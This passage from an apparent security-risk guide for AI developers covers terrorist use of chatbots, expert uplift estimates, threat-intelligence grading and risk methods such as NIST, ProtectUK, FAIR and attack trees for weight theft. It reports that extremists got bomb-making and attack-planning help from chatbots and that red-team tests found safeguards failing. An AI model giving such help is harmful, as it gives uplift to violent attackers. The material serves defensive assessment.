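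### What have terrorists done with chatbots?

A typical bomb or knife attack would not count as catastrophic under Meta's criteria, and Meta leaves harms that don't meet those criteria to its other safety processes. Yet almost all the public evidence of terrorists using chatbots involves conventional attacks.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, reviewed that evidence in October 2026. Its paper *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots provided support. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning but have released few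 details.

The count shows that violent extremists use chatbots, which is unsurprising because so many people do. It does not show how many of the plots would have gone just as far without one. Failed plots may also be overrepresented among the known cases, because police can more easily examine the phone of someone they have arrested than that of someone they never identified.

There is similar uncertainty about a deadlier case outside the region that ICCT studied. According to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, the online watchdog Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the fatal explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. This does not show that the cell learned anything it could not have found elsewhere.

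The best evidence that AI has actually helped attackers comes from West Africa. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), according to dexteringram's *The handler was the app*. She found that the groups had specialised AI units and internal training, and that AI had helped them plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. ADF Magazine quotes one former Boko Haram member as saying, "We used it a lot." According to ICCT's summary, the groups also used chatbots to make explosive devices more powerful.

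These accounts describe improvements in the groups' work, so they are closer to evidence of uplift than a list of questions found on a phone. But they rely on memory, and there is no similar group without AI to compare against. Acting on the AI's help could also kill fighters. ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which Juelich treats as a warning about chemical and biological attacks.

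The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that Tech Against Terrorism had sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and that 32 per cent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. ICCT describes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which is a different finding. The problem would be narrower if nine models gave all the usable answers than if all 27 each answered a third of the requests. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed the watchdog's safety test. These results measure how often safeguards fail, but they do not measure uplift, because a usable answer may also be easy to find with a search engine.

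The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke accept that new technologies have often made terrorists more effective, but warn against assuming that every new tactic will transform terrorism. A developer has enough evidence to assume that terrorists will try to use its model. The evidence also suggests that the model would provide some uplift for conventional attacks, though the size is unknown, and it gives little basis for estimating uplift for mass-casualty weapons.

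### Are the stage probabilities only guesses?

The main objection to the method is that nobody knows the chance of passing each stage. Murray and colleagues get their figures by asking experts. Each expert looks at a test task and estimates how likely attackers would be to pass a stage if they had a model that could only just solve that task. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. After a group discussion, everyone estimates again. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the resulting harm, which produces a range of results.

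Small errors in the estimates compound when the assessor multiplies them. If the true chance at each of the four stages in the invented example were two-thirds of the figure given, the chance of success would be only about a fifth as high. The assessor can also underestimate the risk by treating linked stages as independent. Suppose two stages each stop half of all groups. If the stages are independent, a quarter of groups pass both, but if the same competent half passes each stage, half of all groups pass both. Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, because a model that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at others. A scenario with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be linked, and most assessors assume that none are.

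Jackson and colleagues also report that participants worried that detailed risk models could give a false sense of accuracy. Assessors cannot check their estimates against catastrophes that have not happened, and they can model only some of the possible scenarios, so their estimate of the total risk may be too low. The method is therefore better suited to comparing safeguards than to showing that an AI model is safe.

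Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". If one expert calls the risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know whether they disagree. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, nine experts estimated how AI would affect a ransomware attack. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm than about the chance of passing each stage. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Still, the pattern of disagreement suggests that the stage probabilities, which attract most of the criticism, may not be the weakest part of the calculation.

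Showing where experts disagree does not resolve the disagreement, and experts who agree can all be wrong. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues found uplift in seven of its nine scenarios with the best AI systems of 2025, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts made estimates for only one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also used an AI model playing five cyber-security experts. In the scenario that the human experts assessed, the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower than theirs. Terrorist attacks are rarer than cyber crime and leave fewer records, so estimates for them will be even less reliable.

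Numerical estimates make some errors easier to find. One of the cyber scenarios predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve a particular set of security tasks, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens. An assessor can also vary each estimate to see which ones change the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which may be all a developer needs to know to decide what to fix.

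## Where does threat information come from, and how far can it be trusted?

A developer can't estimate how many people might attack it or misuse its models without information about them. Some of that information comes from the company's own records, and the rest from governments, police, researchers and other developers, who often repeat one another. An assessor therefore has to judge how reliable a piece of information is before using it to change the risk register.

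### A developer's own records

| Record | Threats it can reveal | Threats it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Staff or intruders who open unusual files or copy a lot of data | Conversations, photographs of a screen, and theft that looks like normal work |
| Past incidents and near misses | Weaknesses that burglars, trespassers and careless staff keep finding | New kinds of attacker, and incidents nobody noticed |
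| Banned accounts | Distillation and attempts to misuse a model | Users who spread their requests over many accounts or use another company's model |
| Staff reports | Strange approaches at conferences, threats, strangers near the office | Approaches that staff enjoy, or are too embarrassed or frightened to report |
| Hiring and leaving records | False identities, unexplained gaps in a career, moves to a rival | Honest recruits whom someone pressures later |

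These records are more useful when combined. The security team may know that an engineer has downloaded hundreds of documents, while only the personnel department knows that he is about to leave. The period the records cover also matters. A check of Linwei Ding's last month at Google would have found the files he downloaded in December 2023, but not his uploads to a personal account, which had ended about eight months earlier.

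Counts from internal records are easy to misread. A near miss is an attack or mistake that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a guard stops a stranger who has followed an employee through a door. Twenty near misses in a year might mean the door is poorly secured, or that the guards are unusually alert. If managers punish people for reporting mistakes, fewer will be reported while the danger stays the same. A rise in banned accounts may only mean the company has improved its filters.

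### Governments and police

Anyone can read NPSA's public guidance, and British companies can join ProtectUK for free or ask their local police force for a counter-terrorism security adviser. These sources describe attackers' usual methods well, but they rarely cover threats to a particular company.

The NCSC can give companies more specific information through its free Early Warning service, which alerts registered companies when the NCSC learns of suspicious activity on their networks. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) urged firms to sign a public pledge that includes joining the service. Early Warning can alert a company to a hacked server, but it doesn't detect insider risks such as a bribed cleaner or an indiscreet researcher.

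The NCSC also publishes assessments that combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public information. These give developers the benefit of secret information that they can't see or check themselves. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that in October 2026 McCallum announced the launch of MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre. Developers may see little of the centre's work.

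Some American writers want governments to share more intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks argued for new structures to exchange national-security intelligence with frontier developers, partly because private companies now know a great deal about AI that officials do not. Even with such structures, a small developer might have nobody with the security clearance to read what it received.

Joint advisories, such as the American one on distillation in September 2026, are free to download and often list signs companies can look for in their own logs. National assessments are usually broader. Ireland's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026) draws on a literature review, a survey and interviews with public bodies. It divides attackers into states and their proxies, which are usually well funded, and non-state groups, such as criminals and politically motivated hackers.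 It also recommends public resources such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems.

The Irish assessment is for public bodies that use AI, so it covers little about the theft of weights from a developer, but it is still useful for understanding customers. NCSC-IE treats suppliers as both an asset and a source of risk. It found that few of the organisations it surveyed had monitoring designed for AI, so a developer that relies on customers to report attacks on its models may hear about very few of them.

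### Other developers

An attacker banned by one AI company can open an account with another the same day. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies outside the forum do not receive this information. Even members have reason to hold back, because rivals can learn where a company is weak from its report of a successful attack.

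The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a larger industry body that covers terrorist use of technology. It runs sessions where staff from member companies present their experience and discuss current threats and joint solutions (GIFCT, 2025). Developers get access by applying for membership.

Companies outside both forums can read the threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about accounts they have caught misusing their models. These reports are often detailed and draw on requests the company has seen itself. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and none can describe the users it failed to catch, so the reports are better evidence that a type of misuse exists than of how common it is.

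### Is information about terrorists too scattered?

Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap* that nobody brings together what companies, governments and researchers know about terrorists' use of AI. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), GIFCT's academic research arm, published the article on its website in August. There is information in usage policies, the technical documents that accompany new models, incident databases and academic experiments. Yet none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk.

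Testing has been similarly irregular. Heath found only two public academic tests of how models respond to terrorists' requests, one using 2,250 requests and the other 3,840. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both, but neither team repeated its test, so the results can't show whether models are improving. Tech Against Terrorism released the first specialist benchmark in July 2026.

The industry's older tools also fit chatbots poorly. GIFCT's shared database contains digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos, which help platforms recognise copies. An AI-generated video may have no earlier copy to match, and a video's fingerprint can't show how someone persuaded a chatbot to help with a bomb.

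Heath proposes a dedicated channel, perhaps within GIFCT, through which AI companies, platforms and governments would submit information, including patterns of misuse and the wording people use to get past safeguards. Analysts would check it and send the results back. Heath also wants regular tests by specialists, and permanent staff working on the subject in government AI institutes.

The case for checking information centrally is good, because a plot, like a distillation campaign, may be spread over several companies. The evidence that companies neglect terrorism is weaker. Heath acknowledges that OpenAI's framework names terrorists as possible users of chemical or biological weapons, and that Anthropic included extremism when testing recent models. A company may also be working on terrorism even if its framework has no separate heading for it. Heath tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic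 and runs a company that works on such tests, and so has a financial interest in more testing.

A shared channel for threat information would also bring risks. A collection of phrases that defeat safeguards would be valuable to thieves, and one company's mistaken suspicion could quickly lead several companies to ban the same customer.

### Grading the source and the report

British police grade a source separately from the information it provides, because a source's honesty does not determine whether a particular report is true. A truthful person can, for example, repeat a false rumour. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report* (2015) gives three grades for sources. Grade 1 means reliable, which requires both competence and a good record, grade 2 means untested, and grade 3 means the officer has specific reasons for doubt. A letter then describes how the source got the information.

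| Grade | Meaning | Example at an office |
|---|---|---|
| A | The source knows it first-hand | A guard saw a man try the back gate |
| B | The source heard it from someone else, but separate first-hand information supports it | A neighbour heard about the man, and a camera filmed him |
| C | The source heard it from someone else | A neighbour heard about the man |
| D | Nobody can tell how the source knows | An anonymous note |
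| E | The officer suspects that it is false | A note describing a gate that does not exist |

A final letter shows whether others may lawfully share the report without special conditions (P) or only with conditions (C). For information graded B, the College of Policing warns officers to make sure that the supporting information does not come from the same original source.

### What "likely" means

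British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, called the probability yardstick, so that two readers do not take the same word to mean different things. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
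| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low, based on how good the information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can therefore call an attack "highly likely" with low confidence, meaning that the next report might change the judgement. PHIA, the office that sets standards for British government analysts, also expects them to distinguish between judgements based on information and judgements based only on assumptions.

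The terms can mislead anyone who reads them as ordinary English. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in three, which is too high for a developer to ignore. The forecast is 19 months old, and AI has improved so much since then that a developer should look for a newer one.

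Britain's terrorism threat level uses similar words. On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised it from SUBSTANTIAL (an attack is likely) to SEVERE (an attack is highly likely). Jarvis (2026), in *UK National Threat Level*, told Parliament that the centre sets the level independently. The level was still SEVERE in late September, according to a banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). LOW and MODERATE are below these two levels, and CRITICAL is above them. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines CRITICAL as an attack being highly likely "in the near future".

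The definition of SEVERE is incomplete without a period. Police Professional's *Forces on alert as terror threat level raised* (2026) gives it as the next six months. If the words have the same meaning as on the yardstick, the change took the chance of at least one attack in six months from roughly 65 to 85 per cent. Assuming that attacks happen independently and at a steady rate:

*Chance of at least one attack = 1 − e^(−expected number of attacks)*

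The expected number of attacks in a six-month period rises from about 1.05 to 1.9, an increase of around 80 per cent. The higher figure is still only about four attacks a year in the whole country. If 100,000 buildings were equally likely targets, each would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being attacked in a year.

A developer should therefore use a change in the national level to adjust its own estimate, not replace it, and it needs to know what caused the change. The UK government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributes the rise to Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups in Britain. That rise is a good reason to review the risk of an attack on the street outside a London office. It is hardly evidence about the risk from anti-technology arsonists, and the terrorism level does not measure espionage.

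### One report, graded

Suppose the owner of a café beside the developer's office tells the security manager about a conversation with a customer. The customer said that somebody had offered his friend £2,000 to set fire to the office's loading bay by the end of the month.

The café owner has never given the manager information before, so she is an untested source, grade 2. She heard the story from someone else, so the information is grade C. If she is afraid the customer will identify her, the manager should also mark the report C for sharing, with a condition that protects her name, which makes the complete grade 2CC.

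The manager then estimates the chance that someone will try to start a fire at the office this month. The earlier estimate for an attack on the office was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 a year, or about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 240 a month. Suppose the manager thinks such a story is 50 times as likely to reach the office when someone is planning a fire as when nobody is. Multiplying the monthly odds by 50 gives a chance of between 0.4 and 17 per cent.

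The estimates range from "remote chance" to "highly unlikely". A cautious manager might write "highly unlikely, low confidence", and can clear the rubbish out of the loading bay at almost no cost. The manager should still call the police that day, because a 17 per cent chance of a fire in an occupied building is very high.

The next day a delivery driver tells the same story. The driver heard it from the same customer, so the estimate should barely move. If the manager treated the driver's report as independent and multiplied the odds by 50 again, the top of the range would rise to 91 per cent, or "highly likely". Film of a man trying the gate at night would be independent, first-hand evidence that someone was interested in the loading bay, but it would not show that anyone had paid him.

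### The "anti-tech extremism" documents

In May 2026 WIRED reported that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence offices known as fusion centres had circulated unpublished documents warning of "anti-tech extremism". Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes an assessment by New York City's intelligence and counter-terrorism bureau that rapid progress in AI over the next five years could contribute to large protests and violent extremism. Analysts in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might watch technology sites to plan attacks.

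The agencies' concern is reasonable, given April's attacks on the homes of Ron Gibson and Sam Altman. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) also describes a plot to attack a sporting event outside the White House with explosive drones, which the FBI said it had disrupted. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group whose many grievances included data centres' use of water. This link to AI is weak, but police would have been negligent to ignore the subject.

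Critics object to the agencies' list of suspicious behaviour, which includes taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Peaceful protesters do all of these things. Spencer Reynolds, a civil-rights lawyer, told WIRED that intelligence reports have often treated protest or strong opinions as "precursors to violence". The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

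One bulletin supports the critics' concerns. For *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin, which a Philadelphia fusion centre had sent to police across the country in December 2025. The centre's analysts wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, but admitted they had no specific information about plans in the area. Their evidence included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the science-fiction novel *Dune*. They also listed disruptive but constitutionally protected protest as an indicator of risk.

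In that judgement, "likely" applies to being interested, a claim that almost nothing could prove wrong. A developer needs an estimate of the chance of an attack, which the analysts did not give. By PHIA's standard, they should at least have made clear how much of the judgement rested on assumption.

Protest is also a poor warning sign because it is common and an attacker might not attend one. If 100 different people attended each of the 75 or so demonstrations that ACLED counted in early 2026, and one of them was planning an attack, a list of everyone present would contain about 7,500 innocent people.

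The number of articles about the documents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Computing summarised WIRED's story, and Abrams relied on existing reporting. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes AI industry groups' efforts to have AI designated as critical infrastructure, which would let companies and federal police exchange more information about citizens. Supporters argue that AI is now part of almost every other critical sector, while Boguslaw's sources say the designation would mainly increase surveillance of critics. Boguslaw also reported the WIRED story, so the two articles are not independent. Sledge and Biddle's bulletin is separate evidence.

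A developer can use the American documents to check whether its register includes arson, attacks on power supplies and threats to executives, but it shouldn't raise its estimates because of them. Abrams recommends that intelligence work concentrate on signs of violent intent and preparation, and a company can do the same. Its incident log should include direct threats and attempts to get through a locked gate, but not people's opinions of AI.

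Developers should be careful about what they tell the police. If a developer reports a harmless protester and the police repeat the report in a bulletin, the developer may later read the bulletin as official confirmation of its own suspicion.

### When nobody has detected an attack

A developer that has found no spies may have no spies, or may be unable to find them. Which is more probable depends on how often it would detect an intrusion that had really happened:

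*Chance of a hidden intrusion = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of an intrusion before anyone looked at the records, and *d* is the chance of detecting one. Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. A year without an alert reduces the chance of an intrusion to about 4 per cent for clumsy criminals, whom the developer would detect 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 28 per cent for a state, which it would detect 10 per cent of the time.

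Skilled states are hard to detect because they try not to leave the usual signs. They may use a real employee's password, copy a little at a time or listen from outside the building. They also have less reason than criminals to reveal a theft, since a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to be paid. This fits what government experts told RAND about secret state attacks. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that skilled attackers will be using AI to help them evade detection by 2027.

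The developer can test its detection by hiring specialists to try to steal a harmless file that looks like model weights. If staff notice only three of ten attempts, a year without detected attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. Even if they notice nine, the result applies only to attackers about as capable as the specialists, and an OC5 operation would be much more capable. An advisory may describe a state's methods long after the state first used them, so the developer should also keep its access logs for years so that staff can search them for signs of those methods.

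## Which risk-assessment processes are recognised, and how do they differ?

After grading its threat information, a developer needs a consistent way to turn it into risk ratings. The UK government tells developers to use "recognised processes" for this, but neither it nor NPSA names any.

"Recognised" could mean that a standards body has published the process, that a government recommends it, or that professionals commonly use it. The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 31000, and NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* in 2012. ProtectUK offers a government method for counter-terrorism. FAIR, which estimates losses in money, began as one security manager's method and spread through the profession.

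A recognised process can still produce a poor assessment. NIST describes two tests that are more useful than recognition. A process is reproducible if different experts reach the same result from the same data, and repeatable if the organisation can run it again later and compare the results. A developer's own method could pass both tests if its staff defined every rating and recorded their reasons each time they assigned one.

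### ISO's general process

ISO 31000 applies to any risk in any industry, and ISO/IEC 27005 applies the same process to information security. Both standards and ProtectUK use "risk assessment" to mean identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, which the organisation does after setting its criteria.

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set the context and criteria | Objectives, legal duties, leaders' risk appetite | Rules for rating and accepting risks |
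| Identify risks | Assets or events, threats, vulnerabilities, existing security measures | A description of each risk, with an owner |
| Analyse risks | Evidence about likelihood and consequences | A level for each risk |
| Evaluate risks | Those levels and the criteria | A list of the risks that need action, in order of priority |

Analysis and evaluation are separate steps because different people need to do them. An analyst might estimate that an office has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fire this year, but only the organisation's leaders can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

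ISO 31000 lets organisations choose their own scales and techniques. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers accidents and market changes as well as attacks, and it has no scale for an attacker's skill or intent. If a developer says it follows ISO 31000, outsiders therefore learn the order of its steps but little about how it chose its ratings.

The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018. ISO is preparing a third edition, and comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to *ISO/CD 31000*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

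### How NIST rates an attacker

The American guide is mainly for federal agencies, but companies can use it voluntarily. It is 14 years old, and NIST's list of publications, updated in February 2026, includes no newer revision.

The process has four steps: prepare for the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and keep them up to date. While preparing, staff define the purpose, scope, assumptions and sources of information, and choose which factors to rate. They then identify attackers, what they might do, and the vulnerabilities they could exploit. After rating likelihood and impact, staff list the risks in order of priority.

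NIST's sample scales rate a deliberate attacker on three factors:

| Score | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (very high) | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up coordinated attacks | Destroy or severely disrupt the organisation's core work | Persistently studies one organisation, down to particular staff and suppliers |
| 8 (high) | Sophisticated, with significant resources | Disrupt critical parts of that work, or get into position to do so, while staying hidden | Uses reconnaissance to pursue one organisation and its key staff |
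| 5 (moderate) | Moderate skill and resources | Obtain or change specific sensitive information without detection | Uses public information to pursue specific valuable organisations |
| 2 (low) | Limited skill and resources | Obtain sensitive information, with no concern about detection | Looks for easy victims within a valuable class |
| 0 (very low) | Very limited skill and resources | Disrupt or deface systems, with no concern about detection | May have no particular victim in mind |

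The intent scale combines how much damage attackers want to do with how carefully they hide. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to copy a developer's weights secretly might score 10 for capability and targeting but only 5 for intent, because it wants to obtain information rather than to destroy the company. An assessor who read that 5 as weak interest would badly underestimate the service.

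NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to combine the three scores. Assessors use them to judge how likely the attacker is to start an attack, and separately rate how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started. One table combines those two ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with impact. For the bribed cleaner, the result might be:

| | While the pass opens the server room | After the developer cancels the pass |
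|---|---|---|
| Chance that the service tries | Moderate | Moderate |
| Chance that an attempt does harm | High | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Moderate | Low |
| Impact | Very high | Very high |
| **Risk** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The guide suits physical attacks less well. Its sample list of adversaries covers insiders, competitors, customers and states, but the guide classes bombing with floods and earthquakes as a disaster outside the organisation's control. An assessor who followed this classification would rate a bombing by how widely its effects spread rather than by the bomber's capability and intent.

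The frequency scale for such disasters also groups rare events together, rating anything that happens less than once in ten years as "very low". The earlier estimate for an attack on the city office, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 a year, falls entirely within that category. The tables therefore give a risk no higher than "moderate" across that fiftyfold range, even with the highest ratings for harm and impact.

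### ProtectUK's four-by-four matrix

ProtectUK offers a ready-made method for people assessing terrorist risk for the first time. Its five stages are to identify risks, assess them, treat them, record the actions and review the results.

ProtectUK's *Stage 1* (2024) describes the first stage, in which the assessor decides which of six threats are relevant: a marauding attack (in which attackers move through a place hurting people), a vehicle used as a weapon, a homemade bomb, fire, a chemical, biological or radiological attack, and a cyber attack. The assessor then lists existing security measures, including any introduced for other reasons, such as fire safety. Next, the assessor identifies vulnerabilities and turns them into scenarios with a threat, an event and a consequence.

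The second stage is to rate each scenario. ProtectUK's *Stage 2* (2024) suggests writing a short statement of the cause, the event and its consequences. One for the city office might read: "Because the loading-bay camera is broken and rubbish collects there, someone could start a fire, injuring staff and closing the office."

The assessor rates the likelihood of each risk on a four-level scale, then its impact in up to seven areas: life and safety, finance, organisation, operations, environment, law and reputation. Only the highest impact rating counts, so a fire that could kill someone keeps its high rating even if it would cost the company little money. A matrix of 16 boxes combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating of low, medium, high or very high. For example, "possible" likelihood and "major" impact give a high risk, which ProtectUK considers unacceptable. The output is a list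 of risks in the order the organisation should deal with them.

A developer that copies a risk matrix also adopts somebody else's tolerance for risk. Only three of the 16 boxes in the matrix in ProtectUK's *Risk Management Basics* give a low risk, whereas 15 of the 25 boxes in NIST's sample table are low or very low. ProtectUK warns that organisations which use its approach unchanged may spend too much or too little on security.

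ProtectUK calls its result an "inherent" risk score, although the score takes existing security measures into account. Many organisations use "inherent" for the risk before any measures, so a developer should check how two risk registers define the term before merging them.

Of the six threats, only cyber attacks can include spying. None of them covers a bribed cleaner who carries out a disk, so a developer needs another method to assess the risk of espionage.

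### FAIR's estimates in money

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, replaces ratings with estimated frequencies and costs:

*Expected loss a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt causes a loss × average loss*

Multiplying the first two quantities gives the expected number of losses a year. Suppose thieves try to take laptops from the office six times a year and succeed half the time, and each theft costs the company £4,000. The expected loss is £12,000 a year. Lockers that halved the thieves' success rate would save £6,000 a year, so they would be worth buying at £2,000 a year but not at £10,000.

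The assessor enters a range for each quantity and runs a simulation, as Murray and colleagues do, to show how much the yearly loss could vary. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* argues that companies often measure market and credit risk this way, so leaders need comparable figures for cyber security when they divide money among all their risks.

This argument is convincing for laptops, because a company can count thefts and look up prices, but it is weaker for model weights, because there are few known thefts. FAIR also counts harm to outsiders mainly when it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the company. If a thief used a stolen model to hurt outsiders, the calculation might leave out most of the harm. A developer that uses FAIR should therefore estimate harm to outsiders separately.

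### Should an assessment start from assets or events?

NPSA's process starts from assets, while ProtectUK's ready-made method starts from events. In ProtectUK's example, an asset-based assessor examines a broken security camera and realises that a terrorist could use the gap in coverage to hide a bomb. An event-based assessor starts with the scenario of a terrorist bombing important infrastructure and adds detail as needed.

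Suppose two assessors consider a fire at the developer's office. The event-based assessor chooses "fire" from the list of threats, asks where someone could start one, and identifies the loading bay, with its rubbish and broken camera. The assessor then considers the consequences. Smoke might injure people, and the office might close for weeks. The alarm would also empty the building, leaving the server room unattended and perhaps unlocked.

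An asset-based assessment starts with what needs protecting, such as a server room that holds a copy of the model weights. The assessor then looks for weaknesses, such as an outdated pass list or a broken camera on the route from the loading bay, and asks who could exploit them. The broken camera could help an arsonist, but also a thief who carries a disk out through the bay.

Both assessors find the fire. The first also finds the danger of an evacuation, which an inspection of the server room on an ordinary day could easily miss, while the second finds the theft, which someone thinking only about fire would have no reason to consider. Because the choice of starting point can hide some risks, NIST recommends checking an assessment from a second one. A developer that has already listed its assets can add an event-based check in an afternoon.

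### What does "likelihood" measure?

NPSA defines likelihood as the chance "of the threat event occurring". The sample scale in ProtectUK's guidance instead rates a risk as "likely" if a terrorist "will likely succeed in a method of attack", and as "very unlikely" if the terrorist has very little chance of succeeding. Readers could take this to mean the chance of success once an attack has begun, which can be high even when an attack is extremely improbable.

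In ProtectUK's instructions, likelihood could mean the chance that someone attempts an attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. ProtectUK defines it as the chance of an event and tells assessors to consider the attacker's motivation, which affects whether anyone tries. But staff training and inventory checks reduce the likelihood of "a successful attack" in its worked example about contaminated food.

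The table uses invented figures to show what happens when two teams at the same developer use different meanings.

| | Fire in the loading bay | Theft of weights with a stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries this year | 2% | 95% |
| Chance of success if someone tries | 70% | 3% |
| **Chance of a successful attack this year** | **1.4%** | **2.9%** |

The building team rates the chance that an attempted arson would succeed, which is 70 per cent, and records it as "likely". The network team follows NPSA's definition and rates the chance that the weights will be stolen, which is 2.9 per cent, and records it as "very unlikely". In the shared register, the fire therefore appears far more likely than the theft, although it is half as likely.

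If the network team had instead rated the chance of an attempted theft, it would have written "likely" for a 95 per cent chance. Both risks would then look urgent, and the register would not show that success is improbable in each case. Nor would it show the benefit of better security, because a stronger password system might stop more thieves without reducing the number who try.

Mixing the meanings can also make a risk look too small. If an assessor multiplied the 1.4 per cent chance of a successful fire by the 70 per cent chance of success, which it already includes, the result would be about 1 per cent.

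NIST and FAIR avoid these errors by estimating attempts and success separately. ProtectUK's scale can still help to compare methods of attack at one building, where the assessor may not know how many terrorists will try but can judge which doors would stop them. Someone has to combine the scale's results, and RAND's scores for ways of stealing weights, with the chance of an attempt before entering them in a register with other risks.

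### Finding scenarios through threat modelling

These processes can only rate scenarios that someone has thought of. Threat modelling is a group of techniques, mostly from software engineering, for working out how someone could attack a system. The UK government asks developers to do this and to use the results when choosing which attacks to test their models against.

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of attack. To use it, staff draw a diagram of a system and check each part against the list.

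| Kind of attack | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| **S**poofing | A thief logs in as a researcher |
| **T**ampering | Someone alters the training data |
| **R**epudiation | An engineer denies copying a file, and no log can prove otherwise |
| **I**nformation disclosure | An intruder copies the weights |
| **D**enial of service | A flood of requests makes the model unavailable |
| **E**levation of privilege | A customer gains an administrator's powers |

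STRIDE works well for software but poorly for attacks on people. A firebomb would be classed only as denial of service, because it might shut down the servers.

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and splits it into the steps needed to reach it. A small tree for the city office might look like this:

- Take a copy of the weights from the office, which requires **both** of these steps:
  - Reach the copy by **any one** of these routes:
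    - use a stolen staff login
    - bribe or threaten a researcher
    - get into the building **and** open the server room
  - Get the copy out before anyone intervenes

The tree produces three scenarios, one for each route, which the assessor still has to rate. Suppose the login works 10 per cent of the time and the approach to a researcher 20 per cent. An intruder has a 50 per cent chance of getting into the building and then a 20 per cent chance of opening the server room, or 10 per cent for both. If the attacker then has a 50 per cent chance of getting the copy out, the login route succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the researcher route 10 per cent and the break-in 5 per cent.

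Cancelling the cleaner's pass might almost eliminate the third route, but an attacker who could bribe a researcher would still have a 10 per cent chance of success. Halving the chance of getting the copy out would halve the chance of success by every route. Measures to do this would need to cover both file transfers and bags, since someone could carry a disk out through the front door.

Larger trees can produce hundreds of scenarios that hardly differ, so NIST advises limiting the analysis to a reasonable subset. A tree also leaves out how often anyone will try and how much harm would follow, both of which the developer needs to rank the risk.

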